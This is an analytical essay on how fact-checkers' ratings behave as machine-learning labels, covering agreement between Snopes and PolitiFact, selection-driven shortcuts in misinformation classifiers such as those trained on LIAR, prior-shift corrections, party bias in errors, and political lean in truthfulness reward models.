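Fact-checkers who write about the national debt may reach different conclusions simply because they check different statements, and Marietta and colleagues' result doesn't separate this from disagreement over the same statement. The result is fair evidence of how much help a reader gets on a topic, but it doesn't show that a second organisation would have given any particular statement a different label.

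Software can make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Lee and colleagues tuned theirs on the pairs that Lim's raters had matched by hand, but even on those, a quarter of the matches it proposed were wrong. Among the 228 pairs with different ratings, they found 57 that weren't about the same claim. In one, Snopes had rated True a claim that five people died during the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, which doesn't conflict with PolitiFact's rating of False for a claim that only one person died that day.

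Lee and colleagues did not reread the 521 pairs with identical ratings, but these may also include wrong matches, since two unrelated claims that are both rated False would count as an agreement. Removing the 57 bad matches found among the disagreements raises the share of identical ratings from 70 to 75 percent. But if a quarter of all 749 matches were wrong, about 130 of them would be among the agreements, and removing those as well would bring the share back to 70 percent.

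The researchers explained the 228 differences as follows.

| Reason for the different ratings | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Snopes has finer categories, such as Miscaptioned or Satire | 98 |
| The two sites focused on different aspects | 59 |
| The claims were not the same | 57 |
| Snopes rated the claim Unproven and PolitiFact debunked it | 13 |
| Real contradiction | 1 |

Fact-checkers' rating scales rarely match. Fernández-Roldán and Teira (2024), in *The epistemic status of reproducibility in political fact-checking*, compared the scales of PolitiFact, Newtral and Pagella Politica and found that only True and False correspond. Angie Holan, then PolitiFact's editor, told Poynter that the Washington Post's Two Pinocchios could mean either Half True or Mostly False on PolitiFact's scale. Any table that converts one scale to another will therefore make some compatible ratings look like disagreements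 and hide some real disagreements.

Timing explains only a few disagreements. On April 9, 2021, for example, Snopes gave a rating of Unproven to a claim that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later, PolitiFact rated it False. Arguably neither site was at fault, but a dataset that copies the Snopes rating has a different label from one that copies PolitiFact's. PolitiFact's article also cited the Snopes one. The American Press Institute describes fact-checkers as willing to link to and cite one another's reporting, so matching verdicts aren't always independent.

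The 59 rating differences attributed to focus are the most doubtful ones to set aside. Snopes rated False a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21 percent pay raise. PolitiFact rated nearly the same claim Mostly False, because a spending bill had increased lawmakers' office budgets. Both sites knew that salaries hadn't changed since 2009, so Lee and colleagues are right that they agreed on the facts. But deciding how much credit a related fact deserves is a large part of rating a claim, and the sites decided differently here.

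The researchers also devised these categories after reading the disagreements, and the boundaries are loose. The only disagreement they classed as a real contradiction concerned a column in which Ben Carson, later Trump's housing secretary, wrote that anyone involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to mean illegal immigrants and rated a summary of his position Mostly True. PolitiFact took it to include any American and rated a nearly identical summary Mostly False. The researchers could easily have classed this as a difference in focus too, and reported no contradictions.

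The 70 percent and the single contradiction are both defensible, but they answer different questions. How rarely Snopes and PolitiFact contradict each other matters more for judging whether fact-checkers get the facts right. But when a model is trained on the ratings, its training data lacks the explanations that reconcile them. After Lee and colleagues merged True with Mostly True and False with Mostly False, 193 pairs (26 percent) still fell into different groups. Even if all 57 mistaken matches were among these, 136 of the remaining 692 pairs, or 20 percent, would still differ. Many of these differ because Snopes used a category that is neither true nor false.

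### When the raters don't choose the claims

In these comparisons, the fact-checkers had chosen every claim themselves and presumably preferred ones they could settle, which would make agreement more likely. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) instead used 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers each researched every article, and all three agreed on 49 percent. Fleiss's kappa, a version of the measure for more than two raters, was 0.38, and the fact-checkers' ratings correlated at 0.62.

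Experts disagree even about single sentences, which are easier to rate than articles because an article can contain several claims. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems report the news, experts judged individual claims as true or false. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.47 on one set of claims and 0.39 on another. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Experts can agree about what each government has said and still disagree about whether it amounts to most states saying so.

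Fact-checkers covering the same live event also disagree. In *Assessing the consistency of fact-checking in political debates*, Lelo compared the verdicts of five Brazilian organisations on claims from the 2022 presidential debates that at least two of them had checked. He found widespread inconsistency, which he attributed to conflicting methods and different interpretations of the candidates' words.

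### Claims with no single verdict

Some political scientists argue that disagreement is unavoidable because many checked claims have no single correct rating. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, objected that fact-checkers give one rating to statements containing several facts, rate predictions about events that haven't happened, and check claims about causes, which are often open to dispute. In their view, fact-checkers wrongly assume that facts are unambiguous and not open to genuine political debate.

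They argue that a fact-checker may have to combine several assertions to capture what a politician is implying, but that people with different politics will disagree about which context is relevant. Fernández-Roldán and Teira found a similar problem with statistics at Newtral. When a regional president in Spain said that Andalusia had the same number of graduates as countries like Germany, Newtral compared percentages and rated the claim True. When the same politician said that Andalusia had created the most jobs of any region, Newtral compared absolute numbers and again rated the claim True. A second fact-checker could have used the other measure in either case.

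Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had drawn examples from organisations that don't check facts regularly or consistently, so their criticism had its own selection effect. She also objected that they hadn't counted how often some of the problems occur, and offered a study showing high consistency as evidence that fact-checking works.

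Nieminen and Sankari (2021), in *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, examined a random sample of 858 PolitiFact articles. In 279 (33 percent), PolitiFact had given one rating to a statement with several claims. In 92 (11 percent), it had rated something they considered uncheckable, such as a prediction or a vague remark. They thought PolitiFact did well in general, and they didn't accept that subjectivity makes fact-checking illegitimate. But Amazeen's objection about irregular fact-checkers doesn't apply to their figures, because PolitiFact checks facts every day.

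Nieminen and Sankari believe fact-checkers could avoid most combined ratings. They imagine a politician who compares the average salaries of politicians and teachers, using accurate figures that aren't really comparable. Rating the whole statement Half True suggests the salary figures are wrong, whereas rating only the comparison would show that the comparison is the problem. Combined ratings are a bigger problem in a dataset than in an article, where readers can at least find out which part was false.

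In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, Uscinski (2015) also argued, in reply to Amazeen, that fact-checkers might agree because they share political biases rather than because they have found the truth. Agreement alone can't rule this out. But Allen and colleagues found that small, politically balanced groups of ordinary people agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. That would be surprising if shared politics explained most of the fact-checkers' agreement.

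### Errors in the middle and missing claims

The ratings at the ends of the scale are the most dependable training labels. A second organisation would probably also fault a claim that PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire, but it might well put a Half True claim on the other side of the line between true and false. These doubtful labels may not be spread evenly between the parties, since Half True went to Democrats about twice as often as to Republicans in Ostermeier's tally. Error rates can therefore differ between the parties' examples, and a single rate for the whole corpus would not show this.

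Agreement can be measured only on claims that both sites chose to check, so even perfect agreement would not be evidence about selection. Only 6 to 7 percent of Snopes's and PolitiFact's claims had a match at the other site. Lim's 77 shared statements made up 6.5 percent of PolitiFact's articles in her sample and 24 percent of the Post's, which were fewer. Her figure of one in ten comes from pooling the two. When Markowitz and colleagues randomly sampled 100 of PolitiFact's checks of Trump, they found that FactCheck.org had covered 21 and Snopes 8, with no conflicting verdicts.

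The 77 percent overlap between PolitiFact and the Post's Trump database is the exception, because the Post tried to log everything. For the first 100 days of Joe Biden's presidency, the Post covered only 6 of the 11 statements that PolitiFact rated Half True or worse.

Snopes and PolitiFact also publish very different mixtures of verdicts, though they rarely contradict each other. Lee and colleagues found that 28.65 percent of Snopes's articles were rated True or Mostly True, compared with 10.95 percent of PolitiFact's. For each of those ratings, Snopes published about 2.5 other verdicts and PolitiFact about 8.1. If both sites had chosen from the same pool of claims and rated them alike, PolitiFact's selection ratio would have been more than three times as high as Snopes's, counting everything below Mostly True as false. But Snopes covers many rumours that have nothing to do with politics,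 so the pools differ and the real ratio is unknown. The 749 matched pairs don't help estimate it, because they include none of the claims that both sites passed over.

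## What do classifiers learn from these labels?

If the choice of claims for a corpus makes a feature more common in claims labeled "false" than in those labeled "true", a classifier trained on the corpus will use that feature, even if it has no bearing on whether a claim is true. Machine-learning researchers call such a feature a shortcut.

Shortcuts that come from selection are hard to notice because developers usually test a classifier on claims held back from the same corpus. Fact-checkers chose those claims the same way as the rest, so the shortcut works on them too. It can fail on ordinary statements that no fact-checker picked.

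### The speaker's party and record

Each row of LIAR lists the speaker's party and a "credit history", which counts the speaker's ratings in every category except True. Mitt Romney, for example, has 19 ratings of Pants on Fire, 32 of False, 34 of Barely True, 58 of Half True and 33 of Mostly True. Wang trained neural networks to predict the six ratings, first from the text alone and then with these and other fields added.

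| Input | Accuracy on validation set | Accuracy on test set |
|---|---|---|
| None (always the most common rating) | 20.4% | 20.8% |
| Text | 26.0% | 27.0% |
| Text and party | 25.9% | 24.8% |
| Text and credit history | 24.6% | 24.1% |
| Text and all fields | 24.7% | 27.4% |

The table gives little support to Wang's conclusion that adding these fields can bring significant improvements. With every field included, the network classified about five more of the 1,283 test statements correctly than with the text alone, but about 17 fewer of the validation statements. Adding only party or only credit history to the text slightly lowered accuracy on both sets.

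The credit history was more useful in later research. Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, cite two studies in which it significantly improved performance, unlike most of the other fields. They still excluded all speaker data from their own experiments because PolitiFact doesn't sample statements at random. A politician may get a bad record from a few controversial falsehoods while making many uncontroversial true statements that PolitiFact never checks.

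Two equally truthful senators can therefore have very different records, just as two equally truthful parties can have 50 and 69 percent of their checked claims rated false. A classifier that relies on these records will be more likely to label a statement false if it comes from the senator with the worse record.

Leakage could also explain some of the improvement, since the credit history includes the rating of the current statement. If PolitiFact has rated a speaker only once, the history reveals that rating, because a 1 under False means False and five zeros mean True. Subtracting the current rating, as Wang advised, fixes this case but creates a subtler problem. After the subtraction, the Pants on Fire count is 18 in all of Romney's Pants on Fire rows and 19 in all his other rows. A flexible model trained on enough of his rows can learn to infer the rating from the counts. Using only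 the history from before the date of each statement would avoid this problem.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a classifier uses party. In the PolitiFact data from Obama's first term, 69 percent of Republican claims and 56 percent of Democratic ones were false, counting Half True as false. A classifier given only the speaker's party would be most accurate if it labeled every claim false, but so would a classifier given no information, so party would not improve accuracy. It would still change the scores. The classifier would rate every Republican claim 69 percent likely to be false and every Democratic claim 56 percent, and a platform that reviewed posts scoring above 60 percent would review only Republicans' posts.

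### Names in the text

Dropping the speaker fields doesn't remove party information from the data, because politicians talk about one another. In *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 35,014 claims that PolitiFact and Snopes had checked between 2008 and 2023, and searched them for the names of 3,703 Republicans and Democrats. About 27 percent of the claims included at least one of these names, and few of those claims included names from both parties.

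The researchers counted Half True and Snopes's Mixture as false, and got similar results when they left mixed verdicts out. False claims were 88.1 percent more likely than true ones to mention Democrats and 26.5 percent less likely to mention Republicans. This is consistent with PolitiFact's ratings by speaker, in which Republicans do worse, if people mostly make false claims about their opponents.

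A classifier trained on the text alone can pick up this pattern. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that if the classifier would otherwise give a claim a 50 percent chance of being false, a Democrat's name in the claim would raise that to about 65 percent, and a Republican's name would lower it to about 42 percent. The classifier would then be more likely to label an accurate criticism of a Democrat false than an equally accurate criticism of a Republican. Since Republicans make most of the criticisms of Democrats, it would treat the parties differently even without seeing who was speaking.

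Chuai and colleagues present their results as evidence about how fact-checkers pick up false statements. But their data contain only checked claims, so, like the tallies by speaker, they can't show whether fact-checkers are especially likely to pick false claims about Democrats or whether more such claims circulate. A classifier learns the same pattern either way, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether the pattern is an error to remove.

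Some datasets have much cruder versions of this problem. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, trained simple classifiers on only the 40 most common words in each dataset, after removing words such as "the". In TruthSeeker2023, a collection of tweets with crowdsourced labels, nearly all tweets that mention politicians are labeled "false", and the labels vary much only for tweets containing "Trump". "Vaccines" and "michigan" also consistently appear in tweets labeled "false", while "marijuana" and "wealth" appear in tweets labeled "true".

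LIAR passed this test, which is good evidence that a few common words do not reveal its labels. The test is less informative about names, because most are too rare to reach the top 40. A name can also change the scores of claims that contain it without much effect on overall accuracy, because most claims name no politician.

### How little of the text a classifier needs

One way to look for shortcuts is to compare a large model with one too simple to capture a claim's meaning. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, made this comparison on FakeNewsNet, a dataset of news articles with labels from fact-checking sites. Their simple model used the words in the headline but ignored their order. It was right about 78 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for a much larger language model that was also given the article.

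The words that counted most towards "unreliable" included "trump", "brad", "pitt" and "jenner", while those for "reliable" included "season", "awards" and "the". Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the fact-checking sites' selection. Most of the unreliable articles had clickbait headlines about celebrities, whereas reliable outlets mention celebrities less and cover more varied subjects. On r/Fakeddit, a dataset of Reddit posts, the simple model even did slightly better than the large one, at 86.9 percent against 86.4. Its labels come from the part of Reddit where each post appeared, so fact-checkers aren't the only possible source of shortcuts.

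Zhou and colleagues also showed that testing on familiar sources hides the problem. On a third dataset, which labels whole news sites, a large model's accuracy fell from 97 percent when the same sites appeared in training and testing to 80 percent when the test set contained unfamiliar sites. LIAR's standard test set shares many speakers with its training set, so results on it may be similarly inflated.

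In *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection* (December 2025), Hasan, Roy and Nafis compared nine simple classifiers on LIAR's text. When Half True counted as true, the most accurate classifier, a linear model using word counts, was right 62.4 percent of the time. An earlier study had reported 62.0 percent for RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that researchers often adapt for classification. Both figures are only slightly better than answering "true" every time, which would be right about 56 percent of the time.

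On the harder task of predicting all six ratings, some of their models were right more than 99 percent of the time on the training data but only about 25 percent on the test data. This gap is better evidence of memorisation than of the shortcut learning that Hasan and colleagues see in it. A shortcut created by selection would also work on LIAR's test set, because those statements went through the same selection, so it would narrow the gap.

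Hasan and colleagues' broader conclusion that short political statements contain little information about their own truth is more convincing. Pelrine and colleagues got 66.7 percent from a model similar to RoBERTa, so the limit may be a few points higher than Hasan and colleagues suggest, but it is still low. This makes selection more of a concern, because when a classifier beats always guessing the same label by only 6 to 10 points, even a weak cue such as a politician's name could account for a good part of the improvement.

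### Claims that nobody could judge from the text

To test for this, Pelrine and colleagues built a second dataset, LIAR-New, from 1,957 claims that PolitiFact had checked between late September 2021 and mid-November 2022. Three annotators sorted the claims by whether the text gave enough context to judge them. They called 927 claims possible to judge, 581 hard and 449 impossible. An impossible claim might attribute a statement to "the senator" without giving a name, or might contain no factual assertion.

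A classifier that judges truth should do worst on the impossible claims. The researchers trained a version of RoBERTa on LIAR and tested it alongside GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which they had not trained on LIAR. The table gives each model's accuracy, with Half True counted as true.

| Claims | RoBERTa | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | 79.4% | 91.0% |
| Hard | 63.9% | 74.0% |
| Impossible | 83.6% | 71.0% |
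| All | 75.8% | 81.2% |

GPT-4 did worse with less context, but RoBERTa did best on the claims that nobody could judge. Pelrine and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was often using general knowledge, while RoBERTa may have been using patterns specific to PolitiFact's data.

The accuracy figures need careful interpretation because 85 percent of LIAR-New's claims are on the false side, so answering "false" every time would have beaten both models overall. If the impossible claims were false especially often, a model that tended to answer "false" would score well on them. But RoBERTa also did best on the impossible claims by macro F1, which gives the true and false classes equal weight. It scored 71.5, against 58.5 for GPT-4, and a model that always answered "false" could not score above 50. RoBERTa must therefore have used some feature of these texts that correlated with the label.

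The researchers didn't identify it. One candidate is the Flip-O-Meter, whose ratings Wang merged into LIAR's truth scale. GPT-4 declined to rate 69 of LIAR's test statements, and one of the researchers read them and agreed that none could be judged on its own. Some were bare headings such as "On redistricting", which look like Flip-O-Meter entries. A model could learn which rating such headings usually get, even though they contain no claim to assess.

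This evidence dates from 2023 and covers only two models. With the same prompt, GPT-4's accuracy on LIAR also fell from about 66.5 percent in one version to 56.0 percent in a version released three months later, which is no better than answering "true" every time.

### When false claims are rarer than in training

The proportion of false claims also differs greatly between datasets. If Half True counts as true, 44 percent of LIAR's training statements are rated on the false side, compared with 85 percent of LIAR-New's claims (1,663 of 1,957). Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification*, describe a dataset of about 13,000 claims from 115 fact-checking organisations, 95 percent of them labelled "misinformation".

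A classifier absorbs this proportion during training and uses it as a starting point for every claim. If false claims are rarer where somebody uses the classifier, its scores will be too high. Machine-learning researchers call the difference between the two proportions prior shift. Bayes' rule gives a correction:

*corrected odds = classifier's odds × (odds of falsehood in use / odds of falsehood in training)*

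Suppose a classifier trained on claims that are 85 percent false gives a new claim a 95 percent chance of being false. The odds that the claim is false are then 0.95/0.05, or 19. The odds of falsehood in the training data were 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67. If only 10 percent of claims are false where the classifier is used, the odds there are 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The corrected odds are 19 × 0.11/5.67, or about 0.37, which means the claim has a 27 percent chance of being false.

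This is because most of the 95 percent came from the classifier's starting odds of 5.67. The claim itself raised those odds to 19, a factor of only 3.4. The next table shows what the same 95 percent score means for different training data.

| False share in training | How much the claim itself raised the odds | Corrected probability where 10% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 24 times | 73% |
| 85% | 3.4 times | 27% |
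| 95% | not at all | 10% |

In the last row, the classifier detects nothing suspicious in the claim, so its score is just the share of false claims in its training data. For the classifier trained on data with 85 percent false claims, a claim is more likely false than true only if its score exceeds 98 percent.

The shift can also go the other way. Pelrine and colleagues trained RoBERTa on LIAR and tested it on LIAR-New, where false claims were much more common. By the same formula, a claim that RoBERTa scored at 50 percent should have had about an 88 percent chance of being false. This may be one reason RoBERTa did worse overall than always answering "false" would have.

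GPT-4 may show a related effect. When Pelrine and colleagues asked it to rate the truth of LIAR's statements from 0 to 100, the best cutoff between false and true was 71 rather than 50. They took this to mean that GPT-4 leans towards "true" compared with LIAR's labels. But GPT-4 had not been fitted to PolitiFact's mix of claims, and its scores might have suited a wider range of statements in which falsehoods are rarer. Testing this would require its ratings of statements that PolitiFact didn't choose.

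### Why the correction can make things worse

The formula assumes that training and use differ only in the proportions of true and false claims. False claims in training must resemble false claims in use, and likewise for true claims. This would hold if a fact-checker investigated claims at random and then discarded most of the true ones, but it doesn't hold if editors choose claims by how they sound.

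In a hypothetical set of 10,000 statements, 1,000 are false. Editors check 20 percent of the statements that contain a startling statistic and 2 percent of the others, with no other indication of which are false.

| | False | True | Chance of being false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startling statistic, all statements | 300 | 450 | 40% |
| Startling statistic, checked | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| No startling statistic, all statements | 700 | 8,550 | 8% |
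| No startling statistic, checked | 14 | 171 | 8% |

A classifier trained on the checked claims would correctly estimate the probability that a statement is false as 40 percent if it contains a startling statistic and 8 percent if it doesn't. These estimates don't need a correction for prior shift, even though 22 percent of the checked claims are false, compared with 10 percent of all statements. Applying the correction would wrongly reduce the 40 percent to 21 percent.

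In this example, the editors used only a feature that is also in the classifier's input. Actual editors use both the wording and information that isn't in the input, such as a tip from a reader or their own knowledge of the subject. Some also drop claims that turn out to be true. The right adjustment lies somewhere between the full correction and none, and finding it would require knowing how the editors chose claims.

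This kind of selection distorts the true examples most. Few editors would check a statement that the Senate has 100 members, so the claims labeled "true" are mostly ones that somebody thought worth doubting. A classifier trained on them learns to tell which doubtful claims are true. Its training data contains hardly any of the dull, accurate statements that make up much of ordinary political speech, so its scores for those are unreliable.

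### One correction for two parties

The share of false statements in the training data also differs by party, and a single correction does not remove that difference. In the Obama-era figures, the share was 69 percent for Republicans and 56 percent for Democrats. Suppose that in reality 20 percent of each party's statements are false, and that a Republican and a Democrat each make a claim whose wording, apart from any party cue, multiplies the odds that it is false by four. Each claim then has a 50 percent chance of being false.

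| | Republican claim | Democratic claim |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's score | 90% | 84% |
| After one correction for both parties | 55% | 41% |
| After a separate correction for each party | 50% | 50% |

The single correction uses the overall false share of the training data, about 64 percent. It lowers both scores to a sensible range but leaves them on opposite sides of 50 percent. A platform that flagged anything above 50 percent would flag the Republican's claim and not the Democrat's, even though the two claims are equally doubtful.

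A separate correction for each party solves this only if the developer knows each party's base rate of falsehood. If 30 percent of Republican statements and 20 percent of Democratic ones are false, PolitiFact's selection ratios for the two parties were about equal, and the gap in the training data reflects a real difference. The single correction would then be nearly right, giving 62 percent for the Republican claim and 48 percent for the Democratic one, where the correct figures are 63 and 50. Treating the parties as equally truthful would wrongly remove that difference. The ratings can't settle whether the parties are equally truthful, so the developer has to take a position on it.

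A correction by party can't undo the kind of selection in the startling-statistic example, even with the right base rates. If fact-checkers tend to pick flagrant falsehoods from one party and borderline ones from the other, the classifier will learn different patterns for false claims from each party.

### Do classifiers make more mistakes about one party?

One way to test a classifier for party bias is to compare how often it labels true claims by Republicans and by Democrats as false. LIAR lists each speaker's party, so anyone who has trained a classifier on it could run this test in an afternoon. There seems to be no published audit that breaks down a classifier's errors by the speaker's party. The predictions about names and party in this section are therefore inferences from the data, and nobody has measured how large the effects are in a working system.

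The closest study is about news publishers. In *Yesterday's News*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) assembled 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, with a reliability label for each publisher from Media Bias/Fact Check. They trained a language model to label articles reliable or unreliable, then used a regression to estimate its accuracy for different kinds of publisher.

| Articles from | Left-leaning | Centre | Right-leaning |
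|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable publishers | 86% correct | 93% correct | 79% correct |
| Questionable publishers | 46% correct | 46% correct | 31% correct |

The model wrongly flagged about 21 percent of articles from reliable right-leaning publishers, compared with 14 percent from reliable left-leaning ones and 7 percent from the centre. The researchers concluded that such models discriminate against publishers of a particular political group.

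The second row shows that the model also caught fewer of the questionable articles on the right than on the left. It seems to have been worse at telling reliable from unreliable among right-leaning articles, making more errors of both kinds. Unreliable right-leaning publishers were far more common in the training data than unreliable left-leaning ones, but if the model had learned from this that right-leaning articles are unreliable, it should have caught more of the questionable ones. Under either explanation, reliable conservative publishers face more false accusations.

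Some of these errors are also hard to interpret because the labels apply to whole publishers. Verhoeven and colleagues read 157 articles from every class of publisher and judged only 30 to be likely or almost certainly non-credible. When the model classified an article from a questionable site as reliable, it may often have classified that article correctly.

A gap between parties could also come from a model's training before it is given the fact-checkers' labels. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, gave copies of RoBERTa extra training on left-leaning or right-leaning news and Reddit posts, then trained each copy on the same PolitiFact data. The copies were about equally accurate overall, but they behaved differently towards partisan media sources. Since the labels were identical, the difference came from the earlier training.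 Auditors who found more errors about one party would need a similar comparison before attributing the gap to the choice of claims.

*Towards Fair Graph Anomaly Detection* (2024) introduces Twitter and Reddit datasets for testing whether systems that detect misinformation spreaders treat left-leaning and right-leaning users fairly. A system could pass that test and still misjudge one party's politicians, because the test covers the people who share claims, not those who make them.

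## Does rewarding true statements give a language model a political lean?

Errors in a reward model can spread further than errors in a classifier, which affect only the claims it screens. Developers use a reward model's scores to change how a language model answers all kinds of questions. If a reward model trained on true and false statements also gives higher scores to one side's politics, the language model may move towards that side, even on questions with no factual answer.

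Researchers have found that reward models trained on facts about films, science and common misconceptions lean left politically. None of the training sets consisted of fact-checkers' ratings of political claims, so fact-checkers' choices aren't an obvious explanation for the lean.

### From pairs of statements to a model's answers

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, describes the usual way to train a reward model. The developer collects prompts with two answers each and marks one answer as better. When the aim is truthfulness, the better answer is a true statement and the worse one is false. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the gap between the scores determines the predicted odds that the first answer is the better one:

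*odds that A is better than B = e^(score of A − score of B)*

A gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 1 means odds of 2.7 to 1, or a 73 percent chance. Training adjusts the model to raise the predicted chance that the true statement wins. Only the gaps matter, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. A surplus of false claims in the corpus inflates a classifier's scores, but it is less of a problem here because each pair contains one true statement and one false one.

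Pairing true claims with false ones doesn't remove differences between the parties. Suppose a developer takes PolitiFact's ratings from Obama's first term, counts Half True as false, and pairs true and false claims at random. In about 30 percent of the pairs, the true claim comes from a Democrat and the false one from a Republican. The reverse happens in about 17 percent. A reward model given only the speakers' parties would learn to score Democrats about 0.56 points higher, which gives a Democrat's claim a 64 percent chance of being preferred to a Republican's.

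If the model were given only the text, it could use politicians' names instead. Taken at face value, Chuai and colleagues' figures imply that a claim naming a Republican would score higher than an otherwise similar claim naming a Democrat 72 percent of the time.

The developer then trains a language model to produce answers that score higher, while limiting how far it moves from its starting point. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula that this training approximates. For any two answers, it works out to:

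*new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(β × (score of A − score of B))*

The number β sets how strongly the rewards count, and a high β can turn a modest lean in the reward model into a large one in the language model. Suppose a language model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers, and the reward model scores one of them 0.56 points higher. If β is 1, the language model will give that answer 64 percent of the time. If β is 5, it will give it 94 percent of the time.

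### Truth datasets with the politics removed

Earlier researchers had found that language models tend to move left during fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Developers often fine-tune for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, so it was unclear which caused the shift. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested truthfulness alone, using four datasets.

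| Dataset | Contents | Example of a true statement | Example of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | questions designed to draw out false answers | You will see your reflection | You will summon Bloody Mary |
| FEVER | claims about people and things on Wikipedia | Usain Bolt is a sprinter | Usain Bolt is incapable of competing in sports |
| SciQ | science questions | The ozone layer shields the planet from UV radiation | The ozone layer shields the planet from pollution |
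| Generated facts | 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini | Orangutans are great apes | Saturn is the fourth planet from the sun |

They removed the political content they found, then trained reward models from the 160-million, 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained five models for each combination of dataset and size, each on a different split of the data.

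To measure political lean, the researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is in favour of a universal basic income as a remedy for inequality, and the right-leaning one is against it because it discourages work. The reward models gave left-leaning statements a higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the gap was usually wider in larger models. Three existing reward models trained on human preferences also favoured left-leaning statements.

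The 12 results are not independent, because they all use the same test pairs, many of which repeat one another in slightly different words, and the three Pythia models share their pretraining data. A quirk of the pairs or of Pythia could therefore skew all 12 results, while a quirk of any single truth dataset would affect only three.

Evidence on the effect of model size is also mixed outside this experiment. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used a voting-advice quiz to compare language models with German parties, and found that the larger models leaned most strongly towards left-wing parties. But *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) reports no large effect of size among open models trained to follow instructions.

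Fulay and colleagues also used a regression to estimate the lean by topic. It gives a baseline gap between right-leaning and left-leaning statements and an adjustment for each topic, and the table shows their sum. The two groups of models score on different scales, so sizes can be compared only within a column.

| Topic | Models trained on truth datasets | Models trained on human preferences |
|---|---|---|
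| Labor unions | left ahead by 0.23 | left ahead by 0.67 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | left ahead by 0.12 | left ahead by 0.54 |
| Renewable energy | left ahead by 0.11 | left ahead by 0.86 |
| Climate change | left ahead by 0.07 | left ahead by 1.37 |
| Minimum wage | left ahead by 0.01 | left ahead by 0.60 |
| Taxation | right ahead by 0.03 | right ahead by 0.13 |
| Death penalty | right ahead by 0.15 | left ahead by 0.48 |

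Most of the gaps in the middle column are small. The largest, on labor unions, would shift a language model from even odds to only about 56 percent if β were 1, but to about 91 percent if β were 10.

### Where the lean could come from

Some political content may have survived the cleaning. Fulay and colleagues searched the datasets for political keywords and read the matches by hand. About 2 percent of TruthfulQA was political, as was less than 1 percent of each of the other datasets, including 35 items on climate change in SciQ. A second search with GPT-3.5 also found little. A few missed items are unlikely to produce a consistent lean across four unrelated datasets. But both searches could have missed science with political associations, such as the statement about the ozone layer.

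Style is harder to rule out as a cause of the lean. If negative words like "not" are more common in both false statements and right-leaning ones, a reward model could give right-leaning statements lower scores because of their wording. To test this, the researchers trained a very simple model on each dataset, using only sequences of up to three words. On the generated facts, its lean resembled that of the Pythia models, so style probably explains much of the lean there. The other three datasets showed no clear relationship between the simple model's lean and that of the Pythia models.

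That test can detect only wording that appears in both the training data and the political statements, but Pythia can learn broader patterns. Seven of the paper's ten sample false FEVER statements deny or restrict something, with words such as "incapable", "refused" and "only". None of the ten true ones does. A model that learned to give lower scores to denials in general might also give lower scores to statements that a policy discourages work or wastes money, which are common forms of conservative argument. So few samples can't establish this, but *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models often rely on surface features even more than the imbalances in their training data would justify.

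The lean could also have been latent in Pythia before any training on truth. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to classify samples from six training datasets. In the Pile, the collection of text on which Pythia was trained, 4.5 percent of documents were classified as left-leaning and 1.75 percent as right-leaning. Left-leaning documents also outnumbered right-leaning ones in the other five datasets, by between 1.7 and 6.3 to one. If left-leaning positions often appear in the same kinds of text as careful factual statements, a model may represent the two similarly, and rewarding factual statements would then also raise the scores of left-leaning positions.

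Christian and colleagues showed that reward models inherit values from the language models they are built on. They trained reward models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama on identical preference data, then asked for the greatest thing ever in one word. Gemma-based models tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", while Llama-based ones favoured words about individual achievement, such as "freedom". The difference shrank during training, but mostly removing it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. They did not test political lean, but training on 4,000 generated statements would presumably leave much of what a reward model inherits from Pythia in place.

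Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) come closest to a replication in *Persona Perspectives*. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to separate true from false statements on uncontroversial subjects. They then applied the probes to disputed claims about subjects such as climate change, COVID-19 and election fraud. When the model had no special instructions, their main probe gave the median liberal claim an 86 percent chance of being true. The figure rose to 98 percent when they told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat and fell well below 50 percent when they told it to respond as a conservative Republican.

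Neither the claims nor the probe had changed, so the training labels can't explain those shifts. A measure of truth learned from neutral facts can evidently reflect the viewpoint of the underlying model. But these were probes, not reward models. Many of the claims were also factual, so a good truth detector should rate some of the liberal ones as true.

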